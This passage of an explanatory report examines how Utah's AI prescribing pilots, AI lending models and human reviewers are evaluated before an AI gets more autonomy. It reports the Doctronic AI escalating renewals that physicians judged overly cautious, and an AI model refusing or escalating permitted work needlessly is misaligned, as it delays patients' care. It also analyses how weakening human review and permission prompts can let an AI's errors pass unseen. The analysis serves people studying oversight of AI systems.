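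The new rule also counts prescriptions instead of patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. Several renewals for one person are weaker evidence than the same number for different people, because the AI works from much of the same medical history each time.

Collecting the cases could take almost as long as a Utah pilot can last, which is three years with two 12-month extensions. The AI completed fewer than 600 requests in the first nine months of 2026, so even if all of them counted, at most two of the nine groups could have reached 250. At that pace, 2,250 renewals would take nearly three years, even if they arrived in exactly the right proportions. Unless many more patients use the service, the state will face pressure to merge groups or lower the threshold of 250.

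### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician considered renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, physicians judged 31% of these escalations to be overly cautious, which is about 9% of all cases.

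The 97% agreement rate is biased in the AI's favor. A second physician saw only the cases where the first had objected, so the second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. Suppose the second physicians are as strict as the first, and would also want more information for 9% of all recommendations. The cases they saw account for only 3%, so the other 6% would have to be among the recommendations the first physician accepted. On that assumption, the same AI has an agreement rate of 97% if either physician's approval is enough, 91% if only the first physician's counts, and 85% if both have to approve.

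The 91% result is not necessarily poor either, because physicians also disagree with each other. On the same assumption, two physicians would agree on 88% of the recommendations, both approving 85% and both wanting more information on 3%. This is consistent with State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical licensing board in which officials report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that most disagreements carried only mild risk.

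However, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who may be more inclined to accept its product's recommendations, even if they try to be fair. Fierce Healthcare also notes that the sample was small. In March 2026, Stanford Law School pointed out that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's findings. The state has since published the results and started an outside evaluation, which should provide better evidence than the company's figures.

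An early status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, adds that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident in about three months. Physicians were approving every renewal at the time, so that record reflects their work as well as the AI's. The report also says that outside testers who tried to mislead the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought were unlikely to affect ordinary users.

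The live agreement rate of 91% was also lower than the one Doctronic cited at the launch, when it said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). That figure comes from a study, co-written by Doctronic's two founders, of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of the visits, but its leading diagnosis agreed in only 81%. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, while a renewal depends on whether a drug someone already takes still suits them. The study was therefore weak evidence about renewals, and the lower live rate doesn't show that the AI got worse.

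### Tuning the AI between stages

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that in response to the overcautious decisions, the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications. But the state office wrote in its data sheet, which TechTarget quotes, that overcaution was "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and that the office wasn't rushing to reduce it.

Loosening the escalation setting somewhat may be justified, since needless escalations delay treatment and take up physicians' time. But physicians thought 69% of the escalations were right. If a looser setting let escalated cases through without distinguishing needed escalations from needless ones, about seven in ten of the extra renewals would go against a physician's judgement.

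If renewals from before the tuning still count towards the 250, a version that physicians have barely checked could move to the next stage. The signed agreement has no rule for restarting the count. Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, raised a related concern in the medical journal *JAMA Health Forum*. She warned that once an organisation has adopted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than the tool first received.

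The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. That is a good principle, but Doctronic's agreement fits it poorly because it uses the AI's approval rate as a benchmark. Doctronic also charges patients $4 for a renewal, so if it charges only for completed renewals, approving more would increase its revenue.

### The dispute with the licensing board

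On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who renew without this judgement may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also wanted people with medical backgrounds to review such proposals before launch, and accused the state of letting financial motives override that duty.

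The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. Officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state had no financial interest in the result. Their main reason for continuing was that a licensed physician still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care.

This is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it can't justify the later move to retrospective review. The officials' only condition for that move was consistent safety, and they gave no figure for it. The board can't block the move because its role is advisory.

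The board may also have described ordinary renewals too favourably. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that covering physicians often work through a queue of requests with limited review of each. Utah pharmacists can already supply a 30-day emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's authorisation. Matching a hurried physician who has little information is a much easier test for the AI than matching a careful one who has the patient's full records.

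The office acknowledged in the memorandum that this is only a partial defence, because missing records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot targets. The pharmacy database that Doctronic queries shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it doesn't reliably include a recent kidney test or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, while still serving those who decline both. Requiring one or the other would have excluded many people without a regular doctor, including some the pilot was supposed to help.

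The office also proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all reduce clotting, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures. If the patient answered yes to any question, a physician would take over. Patients would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and a headache medicine containing butalbital from the list. Rules like these can protect patients taking uncommon drugs better than a pass mark can, because they don't depend on errors appearing in a small sample.

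The pilot remained controversial. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, so no federal regulator seems likely to set the conditions for giving the AI more control. But the state and the board have formed a joint working group, and officials have invited the board to review agreement rates and escalations as the data come in.

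### The Legion and Nolla pilots

Utah's later pilots have clearer conditions for moving to the next stage. Legion Health, a virtual psychiatric clinic, plans to let its AI renew prescriptions for common depression and anxiety drugs for stable patients. Nolla Health's AI goes further and issues new prescriptions, but only for topical treatments for mild acne.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
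| Cases under prior review | 250 per medication group (originally 250 patients) | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Pass mark for prior review | No figure in the signed agreement | Agreement above 98% | Agreement of at least 95%, no missed hard stops |
| Cases under retrospective review | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with agreement above 99% | Up to the 500th patient |
| Review after that | 5–10% each month | Random sample each month | At least 10% each month |
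| Latest reported stage | Prior review, August 2026 | Not yet launched, 2 December 2026 | Prior review, October 2026 |

The Legion figures come from a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce. Legion's first gate is the one in the earlier example, so an AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a one in eight chance of passing at the first attempt. The second gate is much harder to pass by luck, because it allows at most 9 disagreements in 1,000 requests and this AI would average 30. Having several stages therefore helps, since a later test can correct a mistake made by an earlier one. By then, though, the AI's renewals would be going straight to pharmacies. Even if the state stopped the AI at the tenth disagreement, it would already have handled about 330 renewals on average.

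Doctronic's AI would have failed Legion's gate on its first results, whether the state used the 91% or the 97% agreement figure. It would have failed Nolla's 95% threshold with the first figure and passed with the second. A gate therefore has to specify whose agreement counts and how much agreement is required.

Requiring a higher rate of agreement with reviewers isn't automatically safer. Physicians may rarely disagree about renewing a stable patient's antidepressant, in which case 98% is realistic. But if two physicians agree only about 90% of the time, even an excellent AI is unlikely to reach 98% against an independent reviewer. It could still pass by sending every doubtful case to a physician, which would be safe but leave the AI deciding fewer cases. It could also pass because reviewers had stopped objecting.

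Nolla's gate has a separate rule for the most serious errors. Some conditions, such as pregnancy, severe acne or an age under 18, are hard stops, which means the AI must block the request or pass it to a person. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the AI can't move to the next stage if it has missed even one hard stop, however high its agreement rate. In the first stage, two independent physicians must also approve each prescription, which reduces the chance that an error missed by one reviewer is counted as agreement.

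The weakness is again the number of cases. The state refers to "hundreds of cases" before a pilot can apply to advance, whereas *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports prior review for the first 100 patients and retrospective review until the 500th. Only patients who should trigger a hard stop can show whether the AI recognises one. If 10 of the first 100 patients should have triggered one and the AI caught them all, it could still be missing up to about 26% of such patients.

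Nolla's pilot also has the clearest rule for returning the AI to an earlier stage. The company must report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. The AI then immediately loses its independent authority, and physicians return to reviewing every case. Doctronic's signed agreement has no comparable trigger. The office can ask for a plan to fix a problem, and it can cancel the agreement at any time, but it would have to decide to act. Nolla's published triggers are all single, serious events, so a slow decline in the agreement rate wouldn't automatically bring back physician review of every case.

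Some of the later terms respond to criticism of the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its contract with Nolla, allows outside auditors to validate the company's statistics. It also forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm the AI causes.

None of the three pilots had moved beyond prior review at the last report. Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months after the launch. The pilot's original 12 months ended in October 2026, and the state treats any extension as a new decision. Nolla's AI was already prescribing for some patients in October, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. On 2 December, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions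 in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Legion still planned to start by the end of the year.

The programme is growing before any of these gates has had a real test. In October, Utah approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans or drugs without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). State officials have also asked the licensing board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. The officials have yet to show what they would do if a company narrowly missed its pass mark and asked to try again.

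## Outcomes that shadow mode cannot see: the case of lending

A promotion gate works only if somebody eventually finds out which decisions were right. When Utah's AI declines to renew a prescription, a physician can look at the same patient and judge whether the refusal was right. But when an AI in shadow mode would approve a loan that the loan officers refused, the lender never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

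Researchers call this problem selective labels. The data contain the true outcome only for cases that earlier decisions allowed to go ahead. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits the idea to Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), whose main example was bail, where a court can see how a defendant behaves on release only if a judge releases him. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same problem in hiring, medical testing and content moderation. Lending is a clear case because the cost of a wrong approval is measured in dollars.

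### How a worse AI can look better

In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for the same kind of loan. The lender earns $200 on each repaid loan and loses $1,800 on each default, so it breaks even when 10% of borrowers default. The loan officers approve 600 applicants. An AI in shadow mode would also approve 600, but not all the same people.

| Officers | AI | Applicants | Defaults | Profit if they borrow | Does the lender see the outcome? |
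|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 500 | 20 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Approve | Refuse | 100 | 25 | −$30,000 | Yes |
| Refuse | Approve | 100 | 35 | −$50,000 | No |
| Refuse | Refuse | 300 | Unknown | Unknown | No |

The officers' 600 loans had a default rate of 7.5% and made a profit of $30,000. The AI would have approved 500 of those loans, which had a default rate of 4% and made a profit of $60,000. Judged by the outcomes the lender can see, the AI would have nearly halved the default rate and doubled the profit.

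If the AI took over, though, it would also make the 100 loans in the third row. It would then have 55 defaults in 600 loans, or 9.2%, and a profit of $10,000, a third of what the officers made.

The officers may have refused those 100 people because of something missing from the AI's data, such as a payslip that looked forged. Training on past loans can make this worse. If officers approved self-employed applicants only after seeing good accounts, the self-employed borrowers in the data will have repaid well. The AI will learn that self-employed people are safe to lend to, but not that someone has to check their accounts.

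The same visible results could also come from an excellent AI. If fewer than 25 of the 100 hidden borrowers would have defaulted, the AI would beat the officers. The lender knows only that somewhere between 0 and 100 of them would have defaulted, so the AI's total profit could be anywhere from a loss of $120,000 to a gain of $80,000.

In breast screening, researchers could compare the AI with people by finding out which was right wherever the two disagreed. In this lending example, the AI and people disagree about 200 applicants, and the lender can find out which was right for only half of them.

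The shadow run does support a smaller handover. The lender could let the AI veto loans that officers want to make, which would leave the 500 loans in the first row and their $60,000 profit. The lender knows every outcome behind that estimate. The veto would hurt some applicants, since 75 of the 100 people it turned away would have repaid.

### How much real loan data leaves out

The hidden group is often much larger than in this example. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records of 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, a US online lender. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, and 8,644 of them (16%) defaulted. It rejected the other 337,277 applications, so 86% of applications have no repayment outcome.

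The two groups' records also differ. For rejected applicants, the files list the amount requested and a credit score. For borrowers, they list the midpoint of a score range and a loan amount that LendingClub's staff had sometimes reduced. An AI trained on the borrowers would therefore receive slightly different inputs when it scored the rejected applicants. A similar problem, a change in image format, ruined the first Toronto kidney trial.

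Missing outcomes can hide unfairness as well as losses. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) studied loan applications to CommBank, an Australian bank, which could see defaults only on loans it had funded. People from disadvantaged regions made 21.7% of the applications but received 19.7% of the funded loans. To test how much the missing outcomes mattered, the researchers simulated an outcome for every applicant, then trained models as if only the funded applicants' outcomes were known. Testing the models on funded applicants alone gave misleading estimates of their performance on all applicants.

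### Estimating the missing outcomes

Lenders have several ways to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. Each depends on an assumption that the loan data can't fully confirm.

**Reject inference** fills in refused applicants' missing outcomes using data from similar borrowers who were approved. The lender trains a model on approved loans, uses it to estimate each refused applicant's chance of default, and then retrains or tests the AI with those estimates included. This assumes that refused applicants would default as often as approved ones with the same recorded data.

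In the example, the 100 hidden applicants resemble borrowers with a 4% default rate, so reject inference would predict 4 defaults instead of 35. A lender could correct for this by assuming that refused applicants are, say, twice as risky as they look, but that would still give only 8 defaults. The lender would have to assume they were more than six times as risky before the AI looked worse than the officers. Even when nobody knows the true multiplier, calculating this threshold is useful because the lender can then judge whether a multiplier that high is plausible.

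**Data from other lenders** can replace some of the guesses. Upstart's *2025 Annual Report* describes how the company, which runs an AI lending marketplace, matched past applicants to similar loans they had taken elsewhere. Upstart reports that the gain in accuracy was more than 100 times as large on loans it hadn't previously won. Real repayment data is better evidence than an estimate, but this data excludes people whom every lender refused, and the other loans may have had different terms.

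**Contraction**, the method Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed, compares lenient and strict decision-makers. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 10,000 applications to a lenient officer and 10,000 to a strict one. The lenient officer approves 8,000, of whom 960 default. The strict officer approves 6,000, of whom 540 default. The AI then removes the 2,000 borrowers it rates riskiest from the lenient officer's 8,000. If 500 of those 2,000 defaulted, the remaining 6,000 loans include 460 defaults, 80 fewer than the strict officer's 540.

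That comparison uses only real outcomes, which is its great strength. But the two officers must receive similar applicants, so it fails if the lender sends difficult cases to its most experienced staff. The method also can't test an AI that would approve more people than the most lenient officer does.

Contraction gives good evidence for using the AI as a second filter, but weaker evidence for replacing the lenient officer. The 460 defaults occurred after she first refused 2,000 people and the AI then refused 2,000 more. If the AI worked alone, it might approve some of the people she refused. The evidence for replacing her is stronger when she refuses very few people.

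Later researchers have used differences between officers to train models as well as test them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) took 10,459 approved home loans with known outcomes, assigned them at random to ten simulated officers, and hid some of the outcomes. One of its methods uses the differences between officers to calculate a range for the AI's error instead of a single figure, and this version tended to be more stable. Because the officers were simulated, the experiment doesn't show whether real officers differ enough for the method to work.

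**Off-policy evaluation** reweights past decisions to estimate what a different decision-maker would have achieved. The standard formula for the AI's average profit per applicant is:

V = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] · rᵢ

Here n is the number of applicants, xᵢ is the recorded data on applicant i, aᵢ is the officers' decision (approve or refuse), and rᵢ is the resulting profit, which is zero for a refusal. For an applicant with data xᵢ, μ is the probability that the officers would make decision aᵢ, and π is the probability that the AI would.

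Suppose that officers approved 20 of 100 similar applicants and that the AI would approve all 100. Each of the 20 loans then has a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. If 3 of the 20 defaulted, the loans lost $2,000 in total, so the estimated loss from approving all 100 is $10,000.

The formula fails when officers never approved a certain kind of applicant, as happens if the lender refuses everyone below a fixed credit score. There are no loans to reweight, so these applicants add nothing to the total, and the formula in effect assumes that lending to them would break even. The estimate is also unreliable when approvals are rare. If officers had approved only 1 of the 100, the estimate would be a gain of $20,000 if that person repaid and a loss of $180,000 if he didn't.

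Off-policy evaluation also assumes that the recorded data include everything that affected both the officers' choice and the chance of repayment. In *AI as an intervention*, Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) recommend this method for medical AI alongside silent trials, and write that clinical developers rarely use it. They also warn that analysts need to check how sensitive the results are to assumptions that may not hold in practice.

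### Lending to some of the people it would refuse

The most reliable way to learn whether refused applicants would repay is to lend to a random sample of them. This removes the effect of whatever the officers knew, because their judgement no longer determines who gets the loan.

*Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes a three-week experiment in which a financial technology platform approved every application without screening. The platform normally approved only about 37% of first applications, so the experiment revealed outcomes for many people it would have refused. But three weeks of applicants may not represent a whole year, and most lenders could not afford to approve everyone.

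A random sample can be much cheaper. If the lender in the example receives 100,000 applications a year, about 10,000 will come from people whom only the AI would approve. The lender could approve a random 200 of them, or 2%. If 70 default, the 95% interval for the default rate runs from about 28% to 42%. The whole interval is above 25%, the default rate at which the AI would match the officers.

These 200 loans would lose about $100,000, but the test is a good investment because handing all decisions to the AI would reduce the lender's profit by about $2 million a year. If most of the borrowers repaid, the test would cost little or even make money.

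The ethical objection is that the experiment would harm some borrowers, mainly for the lender's benefit. Seventy would default on loans that the officers had thought they shouldn't get, and could face debt collectors and years of poor credit. But the other 130 would get loans that they could repay and would otherwise have been denied. Groups that lenders always refuse also never get to show that they are creditworthy, so not experimenting can leave a mistaken lending policy in place.

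A lender can limit the harm by offering smaller loans, waiving penalties, and leaving out applicants who clearly couldn't afford the payments. But each limit also narrows what the lender can learn. Someone who repays $500 might not have repaid $5,000, and the lender still won't know whether the people it left out would have repaid.

### Champion and challenger

Champion and challenger testing is a standard way for banks to replace one model with another. The champion is the system that currently makes the decisions, and the challenger is the proposed replacement. The champion is often a scoring model, since lenders may follow a score almost automatically, as the banks in the SCHUFA judgment did.

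The bank first runs the challenger in shadow mode, which can reveal missing data and strange scores but not how applicants whom only the challenger would approve would repay. The bank then starts a canary release, in which the challenger decides perhaps 5% of applications. Some applicants the old model would have rejected now get loans, so the bank can observe how they repay. If the results are good, the challenger eventually becomes the champion, and the bank may keep using the old model on a few applications for comparison.

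The canary release deals directly with selective labels, but it needs a large number of loans. In the example, the officers' default rate is 7.5% and the AI's would be 9.2%. A test with a 90% chance of detecting that difference needs about 5,800 loans approved by the officers and as many approved by the AI, so the AI must decide about 9,600 applications. If the AI decides 5% of applications, the lender must receive roughly 190,000 in total.

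Most of those loans provide little information, because the officers and the AI agree on four fifths of applicants. The 200 random loans described above all go to people whom only the AI would approve, so the lender can answer the question with far fewer cases. It makes sense to test that group first and to start a full challenger trial only if the results are encouraging.

### What US regulators expect of banks

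On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the other two main US federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on banks' models with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance says that banks generally validate a model before first using it, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it afterwards. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, it should consider controls such as limits on the model's use.

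The current guidance doesn't call for banks to run an old and a new model in parallel. The 2011 guidance came closer. The version held by the FDIC (2024), the federal deposit insurer, describes "parallel outcomes analysis", in which a bank tests the forecasts of both the original and the adjusted model against what happened. If the adjusted model doesn't do better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the original. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick, lists this among the detailed discussions that the agencies removed, along with the analysis of cases where staff override a model.

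The new text also sets no enforceable standards, though regulators can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law. The new text is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance covers ordinary credit-scoring AI but not generative AI or AI agents, because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models and promised a public request for information on banks' use of AI. A bank that wanted to hand loan decisions to an AI agent would therefore have to rely on its own general controls.

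Losing the older text matters less for selective labels than it might seem, because parallel outcomes analysis compares forecasts with observed outcomes, and a refused applicant has no outcome to observe. A bank could have followed the 2011 guidance carefully and still missed the losses in the example's third row.

### Upstart's automated loans

Upstart arranges loans for banks and investors, using AI to assess risk and verify applicants. Its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a report to the US securities regulator, states that 91% of its loans were fully automated in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 92% a year earlier. For personal loans, "fully automated" means that the company needed no human involvement from the first rate request to the payment of the money. For car loans and home equity lines, it covers only the steps up to approval.

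That 91% is a share of the loans made, not of all applications, so it leaves out everyone who was refused and doesn't measure the AI's coverage. Only 19.7% of genuine requests for a rate led to a loan in that quarter. The rest include people Upstart rejected and people who turned down its offer, and Upstart doesn't see how either group would have repaid one of its loans.

The company's evidence on approvals has a related weakness. Upstart's *2025 Access to Credit Report* calculates that its AI approves 41% more applicants than a traditional model, at annual interest costs 33% lower. Upstart built the traditional model itself and trained it on loans made through its own platform, so that model learned from borrowers Upstart had already selected and may differ from what a conventional bank would use. Approving more people is also an improvement only if enough of them repay.

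Upstart tracks repayment by comparing the return investors receive with the return it aimed for when it made each loan. It groups loans into vintages by the quarter in which they were made. Of the 12 vintages of personal loans from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, it expected five to fall short of target: the four from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024, and the fourth quarter of 2024. It still expected an equal investment in all 12 to return about 10.8% a year, in line with the overall target.

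The letter to shareholders in Upstart's annual report sounds more favourable because it uses a different standard. It says that eight recent vintages were beating US government bonds by an average of 7.09 percentage points, and that the smallest margin was 6.23. Upstart later expected three of those eight to miss their targets. A vintage can beat government bonds and still miss its target, because a risky loan should pay much more than a government bond. The target is the better test of the AI, because it reflects what the AI predicted.

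Upstart acknowledges that its models don't predict the economy. In 2022, investors who were worried about the economy began to restrict funding, and rising interest rates made Upstart's loans more expensive. The next year, Upstart introduced an index that measures how much economic conditions add to the risk of its personal loans. In June 2026 the index was about 1.5, meaning that conditions were raising the risk roughly 50% above its baseline. For the lender in the example, a rise of that size would turn a profitable group of borrowers with an 8% default rate into an unprofitable one with a 12% rate.

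More recent vintages have mostly returned to target. Upstart attributes this to stricter lending, a steadier economy and better models, but its figures don't separate their effects. The 12 vintages also leave out loans made before interest rates rose. Those loans would have been the hardest test of AI trained in easier times.

### Defaults that take months to appear

Borrowers rarely default in the first few weeks, so a challenger can look safe simply because its loans are new. The problem gets worse when the bank raises the challenger's share, because a growing portfolio always contains many young loans. In this invented example, the two models' borrowers are equally risky at every age:

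| Age of loans | Borrowers who have defaulted by then | Champion's loans | Challenger's loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 9 months | 2.5% | 1,000 | 200 |
| 6 months | 1% | 1,000 | 400 |
| 3 months | 0% | 1,000 | 800 |
| Default rate so far, all loans | | 1.9% | 0.9% |

The challenger's default rate is less than half the champion's, although the two are equally good. The gap arises because the challenger's lending is growing, which makes its loans newer on average, so it gives the bank no reason to promote the challenger. Comparing loans of the same age would correct for this, but only the challenger's first 100 loans have a full year of results, and the four or so defaults among them are far too few to judge by.

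A shorter-term measure, such as missed payments in the first five months, gives earlier results. The 2011 guidance recommended supplementing long-term tests of a model with evaluation over shorter periods. Early missed payments are only a partial substitute for long-term outcomes, though, because people who can't afford the first payments may differ from people who lose their jobs two years later.

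Waiting a year doesn't protect a lender against a change in the economy either. A champion and a challenger that lend in the same months face the same conditions, so comparing them is still fair. But both may underestimate risk, and the one that does better in good times may do worse in a recession. The 2011 guidance warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic when conditions are good.

Rolling back to human decisions stops new mistakes, but the loans already made stay on the books for years. In the first half of 2026, Upstart's marketplace recorded 983,370 loans and withdrawals from credit lines. If a lender of that size promoted a faulty AI and the first defaults took six months to appear, it could make close to a million loans before it had reason to stop. A lender's promotion gate therefore needs a pass mark for how the AI's earliest loans perform and a limit on how much the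 AI may lend before those loans reach a set age.

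## How human reviewers change as the AI takes over more

When true outcomes are missing or take months to arrive, an organisation often judges its AI by how often human reviewers correct it. This works only if reviewers keep checking as carefully as they did at the start. But they may come to trust the AI's answers too readily, stop looking hard for errors that rarely turn up, or lose skills they no longer practise.

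### What a falling correction rate can mean

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a month under prior review and gets 5% of them wrong. At first, the reviewer catches 80% of the errors. A year later the AI's error rate is the same, but she catches only 40%. To keep the example simple, she never changes a correct decision.

| | AI's errors | Errors the reviewer corrects | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
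| Careful reviewer | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Same AI, less careful reviewer | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Better AI, careful reviewer | 25 | 20 | 5 |

Between the first row and the second, recorded corrections halve while harmful errors triple. The third row also has 20 corrections, but there the AI makes fewer errors, and only a sixth as many get through as in the second row. The organisation can't distinguish these two situations from its records, because both show 20 corrections and an agreement rate of 98%.

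The agreement rate was 96% when the reviewer was careful, so the AI would have failed a gate set at 97%. A year later it would pass because its reviewer had got worse. It would also meet the condition in Weber and Taneja's promotion rule that the correction rate has fallen. If the AI then decided alone, all 50 errors a month would take effect, when about 20 would have been expected from the records.

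If the AI's error rate is r and the reviewer catches a fraction q of those errors, the recorded correction rate is r × q. The organisation can't work out both r and q from that rate alone, so it has to measure the reviewer's catch rate separately.

### Automation bias

Checking an answer properly takes attention, and reviewers' attention is limited. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military. The review traced automation bias to how people divide their attention, and found that they skip independent checks more often when they have a lot to think about. Language models may make this worse because their wrong answers come with fluent explanations.

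Some of the earlier evidence comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, included in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

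A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects physicians from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each then diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

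Those physicians scored 73.3% on average on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the planted errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases averaged about 28 points. Use of the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. Half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than a reviewer would normally see.

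*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measures more cleanly how AI advice changes physicians' answers, because it recorded their own answers first. 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answer and sources of an AI called CORA and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

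In 48 cases, however, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of them (35%) the physician gave up the correct answer. Physicians did this in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought one of CORA's sources supported its wrong answer, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support.

CORA was still worth having, because it led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and change only 23 right ones to wrong ones. But a reviewer's job is to object when the AI is wrong, and these physicians dropped about a third of the objections they would have made on their own.

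Other specialists have resisted bad advice better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists examined lung samples with an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, but only 12 readings met the researchers' definition of harm from adopting an AI error. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial of AMIE, a language model that helped assess heart patients. The supervising cardiologists identified most of its hallucinations. These results suggest that deference to AI varies a good deal with the task and the reviewer. However, trials are a poor guide to how carefully the same people would check an AI's work after a year of routine use.

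### Vigilance when errors are rare

Reviewers have little reason to keep looking for mistakes when an AI rarely makes them. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an older experiment in which people caught fewer failures when the automated system was more reliable. Even with an unreliable system, they caught fewer than people who did the task by hand.

This can cancel out the benefit of a better AI. If the AI in the example cut its error rate from 5% to 2% while the reviewer's catch rate fell from 80% to 40%, the errors taking effect would rise from 10 to 12 per 1,000 decisions.

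The largest recent test involves Claude Code, a software agent from the AI company Anthropic that can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

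That decline fits a loss of vigilance, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on, fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure to catch it.

The testers also had less at stake than developers working on their own code. Anthropic had an interest in how the comparison came out, because it used the results to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that the testers' approvals are almost no evidence of whether the commands were safe.

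A smaller experiment suggests that people check an AI's work more carefully after seeing it fail, but only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with an AI agent whose output sometimes contained a hidden defect. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. With so few cases, the true difference could be much smaller. Participants also remained confident after missing a defect, so an organisation can't rely on reviewers' own accounts of how well they are checking.

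A more reliable system doesn't always make people worse at spotting its errors. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found no overall difference in how often people rejected wrong advice from more and less reliable systems. People rejected the more reliable system's wrong advice less often only when the display gave the most detail about the advice.

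### Loss of skill

A reviewer who checks the AI's work may get little practice doing the work herself. The best-known evidence that this matters comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

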